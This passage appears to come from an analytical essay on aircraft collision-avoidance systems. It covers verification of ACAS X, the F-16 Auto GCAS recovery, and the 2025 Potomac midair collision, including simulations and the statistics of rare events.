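Because the logic is a table, engineers can also evaluate it state by state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed the probability of a near-collision from each of the 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Simulating each state for one minute would have taken 17 years. Like model checking, this calculation applies to the grid and its assumed probabilities.

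Theorem proving can handle continuous motion directly. Lee and colleagues describe a form that models flight with differential equations and the system's decisions with a state machine. If a safety property fails, the method can produce a counterexample. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues used this approach to determine the positions in which an ACAS X advisory is safe under stated assumptions. They then compared their theorem with a version of ACAS X still in development and found advisories that conflicted with the theorem.

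A simple calculation shows what such a theorem involves. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and one receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Under the pilot model for first commands:

1. Nothing happens for 5 seconds.
2. The airplane accelerates for 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet.
3. It climbs steadily and gains the remaining 61 feet in 2.4 seconds.

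The command therefore has to come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet to produce 100 feet of separation. A command 11 seconds before they meet produces 111 feet, but only 36 feet if the pilot takes eight seconds to respond instead of five. A proof that assumes a five-second response does not apply to the slower pilot, although it remains correct.

An advisory may conflict with a theorem without being a mistake, because in some states no command can guarantee separation and the MDP then selects the one with the lowest expected cost. A counterexample identifies a state where designers need to check whether a better advisory exists. Lee and colleagues point out that applications of these methods often simplify the model or cover only part of the system, which is one reason they also used stress testing.

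### A standard without any installations

The ACAS Xa standard was complete in 2018, but according to the NTSB, no aircraft had an operational system as of January 2026. European regulators did not recognise the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch. ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, was still in development.

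The predicted 20% gain therefore can't be checked against an operating record. Even a large fleet would take a long time to confirm it from collisions alone. If TCAS aircraft had one collision per 100 million flight hours, they would have ten in a billion hours and ACAS Xa aircraft would have eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. Alerts are far more common, so a 65% reduction in them would be much easier to confirm.

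### A system that takes the controls

When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up by itself, rather than only issuing a command to the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a case from May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

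In the paper, safety filters of this kind are meant to enforce the safety limits and, within those limits, stay close to the pilot's or controller's commands. The designers of Auto GCAS instead put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would interfere with ordinary flying and could itself be dangerous. Under this ranking, the system may not prevent a crash that only an early pull-up could have avoided.

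The Arizona case is unusually good evidence that the system prevented a crash, because the pilot had been unconscious and the aircraft, at more than 900 feet per second, would have covered the last 3,000 feet in about three seconds. When an alert pilot brakes or turns at the same moment as the safety system, it is much harder to tell what would have happened without the system.

But one success provides almost no evidence of reliability. The zero-failure calculation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the failure probability. A longer list of saves would still omit the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. Calculating the safety gain and the availability cost from the previous section requires both.

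### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airplane's TCAS had issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but it gave no command to climb.

TCAS suppresses all such commands below about 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes these limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. According to the NTSB, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off had triggered commands in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits.

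Suppression is equivalent to assigning an infinite cost in the MDP to any command below the limit. With the 2011 costs, a command is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by about one percentage point, but no reduction is large enough to justify a command below 900 feet.

The traffic advisory did little to make up for this. Pilots learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and the spoken warning, "Traffic, traffic", gave no direction. The crew would have had to check a display to know where to look while making a demanding turn to the runway at night. They detected the helicopter about one second before impact.

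For the investigation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with other equipment. It ran at least 100 simulations of each setup with different surveillance errors. It assumed that pilots would not react to a traffic advisory but would obey the first command after five seconds.

| Change | Effect on the simulated encounter |
| --- | --- |
| TCAS with commands down to 300 feet | near-collision risk more than 65% lower |
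| ACAS Xa with the present limits | traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, no command |
| ACAS Xa with commands down to 300 feet | near-collision risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, present limits in the airplane | near-collision risk more than 50% lower |

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have produced a command in this encounter, because ACAS Xa has the same limits despite its optimised logic.

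### What a lower limit would cost

The simulations all concern one encounter, which investigators chose because it ended in a collision. They are good evidence that a command would probably have helped these two aircraft, but they include no ordinary landings, so they cannot show how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would cause.

Unnecessary TCAS commands could be common near airports. TCAS often issues them when pilots are keeping a safe distance by sight, because its logic does not allow for the smaller distances that are normal in that situation. Airline crews learn to obey a command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, so an unnecessary one could send an airplane towards other traffic close to the ground.

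As a rough calculation, suppose a lower limit prevented all mid-air collisions, which previously occurred once per 100 million hours, but caused one unnecessary command per 10,000 hours. There would be 10,000 unnecessary commands for each collision prevented, so the change would do more harm than good if more than one in 10,000 of these commands led to an equally bad accident. The command rate is invented, and a real decision would need a measured one.

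Warnings in the control tower show another problem with nuisance alerts. The tower's conflict alert went off before the collision, but the controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The alert had also been audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the previous half hour. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances, and warns that nuisance alerts can make controllers less responsive to critical ones.

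The limit could differ between commands. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested adding height above the ground to the MDP's state and attaching a large penalty to descend commands at low altitude. Climb commands could then remain available. The helicopter was below the airplane for most of the approach, so a climb command might have been enough. Unnecessary climbs would still be a problem, but the optimisation could weigh them against the risk of collision instead of ruling out climb commands.

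The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether lowering the limit in ACAS Xa is feasible, and to require the change on existing aircraft only if the evaluation finds it safe. It did recommend requiring ACAS X itself on all new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The caution about the limit is justified because the drawbacks of extra commands cannot be judged from one encounter.

### What one collision can establish about a model

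A single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen, and it can reveal states and transitions that a model lacks. The 2011 MDP represents two aircraft, an advisory and a pilot's response. In the collision over the Potomac, a helicopter pilot pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet. The helicopter crew carried tablets that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch them on low-level routes, and their helmets could not receive the sound. The model includes neither the blocked instruction nor the tablet warning, however accurate its probabilities are.

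A single collision is weak evidence about how often collisions happen. If one occurs in a given period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that period runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a roughly 220-fold range. One collision therefore cannot show whether the rate of one per 100 million hours was too low.

A single case also cannot show how much each cause contributed. The investigators named several causes, including a helicopter route that could leave only about 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing airplane, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and a high workload in the control tower. The simulated risk reductions of 65% for a lower TCAS limit and 50% for ACAS Xr cannot be added to get 115%, because they overlap: a command in either cockpit might have prevented the same collision.

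Close calls provide better evidence about frequency because there are more of them. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, or about 18 a year. If the events were independent, the 95% interval for that count would be roughly 68 to 105. Voluntary reports miss some events, and we can't tell from the count alone how many close calls occur for each collision. But before anyone died, the reports showed that dangerous encounters were recurring on these routes.
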